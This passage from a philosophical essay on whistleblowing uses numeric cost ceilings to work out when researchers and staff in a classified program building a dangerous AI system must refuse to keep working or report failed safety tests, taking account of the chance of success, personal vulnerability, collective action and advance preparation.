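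Disclosure is seldom certain to work. Writing *p* for its chance of success, the simplest way to allow for this is to multiply the ceiling by *p*, so that

*the duty to disclose binds if N ≤ p × R.*

| Situation | Ceiling for not enabling | Ceiling for warning about one's own past work | Ceiling for exposing others' wrongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure is certain to work | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| Disclosure has a 50% chance | 50 | 17.5 | 10 |
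| Disclosure has a 20% chance | 50 | 7 | 4 |
| The harm is catastrophic and disclosure has a 50% chance | 100 | 35 | 20 |

At a 50 per cent chance, the cleaner may stay silent to avoid losing a job but Mara may not, because the loss counts as 15, which is above the cleaner's limit of 10 but below Mara's limit of 17.5. At a 20 per cent chance, both may stay silent to keep their jobs. Mara would still have to speak out if she stood to lose only a promotion, though the cleaner would not. Mara may not keep improving the system to save her job in any of these cases.

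Under the same rule, each of them must speak if the chance of success is at least *N* divided by *R*. Mara must accept losing her job if disclosure has at least a 43 per cent chance of working, and losing her career if the chance is at least 86 per cent. The cleaner must accept losing his job only if the chance is at least 75 per cent, and he never has to accept losing his career.

Losses can also be uncertain. If Mara had a one in three chance of losing her job, the loss would count as 5 instead of 15, and she would have to speak even if disclosure had only a 20 per cent chance of working. An employee who assumes that dismissal is certain may wrongly conclude that she is free to stay silent.

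The calculation lowers the ceiling for disclosure when success is unlikely but leaves the ceiling for abstaining at 50. Mara may object that this is inconsistent. If the program can probably replace her, her resignation might have only a 10 per cent chance of making a difference. Applying the same discount would lower the ceiling for abstaining to 5, and the prospect of losing her job would then permit her to continue participating.

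This would also reverse the asymmetry. If disclosure had a 50 per cent chance of working, Mara would have to give up her job to warn people about the system, but could keep building it to avoid losing that job. A consequentialist might accept that conclusion because the warning would do more good than the resignation, but most people would find it very strange.

The discount is too large because Mara abstains to avoid contributing to harm, and she achieves that by stopping, whatever her colleagues do afterwards. Disclosing the tests, by contrast, is meant to prevent harm, so it fails if it prevents none. The test in *Individual contributions to collective harm* depends on her chance of being among those who cause the harm, so if the program is 95 per cent likely to use her new work, the ceiling falls only from 50 to 47.5. It should fall further if she is replaceable, though nobody has shown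 by how much. Losing her job would permit her to continue only if the ceiling fell below 15, a reduction of more than 70 per cent.

If the system could cause a catastrophe, someone who thinks ceilings rise with the harm might double all of them. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the ceilings for disclosure return to 35 and 20, and losing a job no longer excuses anyone's silence. Losing a career still excuses the cleaner from disclosure, but not Mara. Prison excuses both of them from disclosure, but the ceiling for abstaining becomes 100, so neither prison nor death would permit Mara to keep working. People who think the ceilings stop rising at some point can reject the doubling.

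Multiplying by the chance of success also gives an awkward result when many lives are at stake. The cleaner would have to give up as much as 20 to be certain of saving one person, but only 2, or 4 after doubling, for a one in ten chance of saving a thousand. We could instead work out the average number of lives saved and then ask how much a person must give up to save that many. But then a one in a million chance of saving a billion people would count the same as certainly saving a thousand, and few people think such a remote chance could require someone to give up her career. The right rule probably lies between the two. So when the danger is very large, a low chance of success reduces what Mara must give up, but by less than multiplying would.

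### When reporting is easier than refusing

Exposing wrongdoing usually has a higher personal cost than refusing to take part in it, but not always. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about killing and letting die. Saving someone can be as easy as throwing a life preserver, while a driver whose brakes have failed may have to cling to a tree to keep his light vehicle from hitting a pedestrian.

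The same pattern can arise in a classified program. Suppose that Mara can report the tests confidentially to an inspector general, with a small risk that counts as 5. If she openly refuses to work, her managers will withdraw her clearance and end her career, which counts as 30. At a 50 per cent chance of success, she must make the report, because 5 is well below her ceiling of 17.5. Even after reporting, she must also refuse to continue, because 30 is below the ceiling of 50 for refusal.

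In a harsher program, the verdicts can reverse. If the state imprisoned staff for refusing, Mara's loss of 60 would exceed the ceiling for abstaining. Her loss from a safe report would still be only 5, so she might be allowed to keep working but still required to report. A person with good grounds for staying in her job may therefore still have a duty to speak up.

Refusing and reporting can be dangerous for Mara if managers would guess from her refusal that she had made the report. She could reduce this risk by reporting first and waiting a short time before refusing, perhaps taking leave or choosing tasks that hardly advance the system. That seems defensible if the delay protects a report that could stop the launch. It becomes harder to defend with each week of useful work she does, because the inspector may already have decided to do nothing.

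### People who stand to lose more

The same penalty does not hurt everyone equally. Losing a job for reporting the tests would hurt a director with savings and offers from other laboratories less than a junior engineer who supports two children and relies on her employer's health insurance.

Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, argues that standard accounts such as De George's and Davis's wrongly treat whistleblowers as if they all faced the same consequences. She proposes that the duty to blow the whistle should grow with a person's privilege in society and at work. She means to relieve less privileged employees of part of the burden, not to demand more of privileged ones than existing theories do. Kenyon also doubts that internal reporting is always a safe first step. Employees with long tenure, high status and credibility have more leverage over their superiors. When others complain,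 management may suppress the concern and still punish them.

Kenyon is right about the difference, but a shared ceiling can explain it. If the director's loss counts as 8 and the engineer's as 25, a shared ceiling of 20 requires more of the director. The chance of success may differ too. Suppose that both helped to build the system, and that officials would act on the director's warning 60 per cent of the time but on the engineer's only 20 per cent. The most that each must give up to warn them is then 21 for the director and 7 for the engineer, even though the engineer stands to lose more.

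The engineer still has to stop contributing, because even a loss of 25 is well below 50. The people the system would kill are no less entitled to their lives because she is poor, though this may seem harsh, since people with little money have the most to fear from resigning. Her poverty does give her a strong excuse if she stays for a while, and it gives her better-paid colleagues a reason to help her leave.

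Membership of a disadvantaged group is only a rough guide to what a particular person would lose. Kenyon herself emphasizes that people can be privileged in one respect and disadvantaged in another. Mara should judge by a colleague's actual circumstances when she knows them. Otherwise, she should remember that managers who discriminate in ordinary decisions may also discriminate when they punish dissent.

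People can also make themselves more vulnerable. If the director read the failed tests and then took out an enormous mortgage, his fear of losing the house would not count fully in his favor. He would resemble Unger's car owner, who, according to Barry, exposed his savings to undue risk. Having children or caring for a sick parent is different, because people have good reasons to take on those responsibilities and cannot drop them when danger appears.

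### Acting together

A group can make disclosure both safer and more effective. Suppose Mara would lose her job if she reported alone, and would have a 20 per cent chance of stopping the launch. Her loss of 15 exceeds her ceiling of 7, so she may stay silent. Now suppose six researchers who worked on the system report together. Their managers can't easily fire them all, so each can expect a loss of only 5. Officials also take six researchers more seriously, so the chance of success rises to 50 per cent and each person's ceiling rises to 17.5. Each expected loss is now below the ceiling, so all six must report, even though none of them had to do so alone.

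A researcher shouldn't be able to escape this duty by waiting for the others. If Mara can safely ask her colleagues what they intend to do, she ought to ask, and she should be willing to join if enough of them agree. So that nobody has to act first, each researcher could give a cleared lawyer a signed statement, which the lawyer may submit to the inspector general only when five others have signed.

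Some of the six may drop out. Murphy holds that a person need do only as much as she would have to if everyone else did their part. On his view, Mara might have to accept a loss of 5, her share when all six speak, but not the 15 she would lose by speaking alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an objection in which two people can together save a third person's life for $20, but one of them refuses to pay his $10. Murphy's view does not require the other to spend the full $20, yet it seems obvious that she should.

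So if Mara's warning would still have a 50 per cent chance of working without her colleagues, she must give it even though she will lose her job. She can fairly complain about the colleagues who left her to do it alone, and they may owe her money or help in finding work. But the people at risk did not make the burden unfair. If the chance fell back to 20 per cent when the others withdrew, she would again be free to stay silent.

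Acting together matters less for the duty to abstain. Mara must give up her job rather than continue, even if nobody joins her, because 15 is far below 50. But if the whole team refuses, each person is harder to punish and the program may have to delay the launch. Researchers who plan to refuse so have good reason to tell one another, though none of them may stay because the others are reluctant to refuse.

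Organizing is risky in a secret program. A colleague might inform the managers, and people who have not seen the tests may have no right to hear about them. Mara should begin with colleagues who already have access. If even that would expose her before she could report, she may have to act alone.

### Preparing before the costs rise

Many of the losses that would permit Mara's silence depend on what she does beforehand. She could find out which officials may lawfully receive classified information and consult a lawyer with a clearance. She could build savings and keep in touch with employers outside the program. She could refuse, as Kokotajlo did, to sign an agreement never to criticize her employer. These steps take time and money, but much less than she might otherwise lose.

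The argument for a duty to prepare resembles Hanna's case of the sleepwalker, who ought to buy the drug that will keep her from becoming violent. Suppose preparing would cost a researcher 2, and there is a 10 per cent chance that she will one day need to leave her program to avoid enabling grave harm. Multiplying the ceiling of 50 by that chance gives 5, which is more than the cost of 2, so she ought to prepare. This discount is fair because she is not yet contributing to anything harmful and may never do so. Someone with no part in dangerous work has a weaker reason to prepare, since the ceiling for her is 20, and a tenth of that is 2.

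Preparation can also remove a permission to stay silent. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the cleaner's ceiling is 10, so he would have to speak if six months' savings reduced the loss of his job from 15 to 9. Someone who avoided saving in order to escape that duty could not fairly rely on the full loss as an excuse, just as the director could not rely on his mortgage. This does not apply to an employee who earns too little to save.

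Mara may have to report more than once, and her losses can add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a series of ponds, each with a drowning child whom a passer-by can save only by making some sacrifice. A good proposal is that the more the passer-by has already given up, the greater the benefit must be before she has to give up more. This is better than setting a maximum for her total sacrifice, because once she reached it, she would not have to spend even a dollar to save the next child. So if Mara has lost a promotion by going to the oversight office and her job by going to a legislator, she may refuse a third step that would end her career. She should still answer an investigator's questions if she can do so safely.

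A researcher who has repeatedly ignored easy chances to report may now have to accept a larger loss than she otherwise would, though she would never have to give up her life to save two strangers. Preparing early reduces the risk of ending up in that position.

Some preparation is too risky or comes too late. Copying the test results onto a personal computer would make a later disclosure easier to prove, but it would probably be a crime and could let the information reach a hostile government. Mara could instead record in the program's secure system when she read the tests and where the files are. Once she has read them, she can't keep improving the AI system while she builds up savings. If the launch is a month away, she has to act with the money and contacts she already has.
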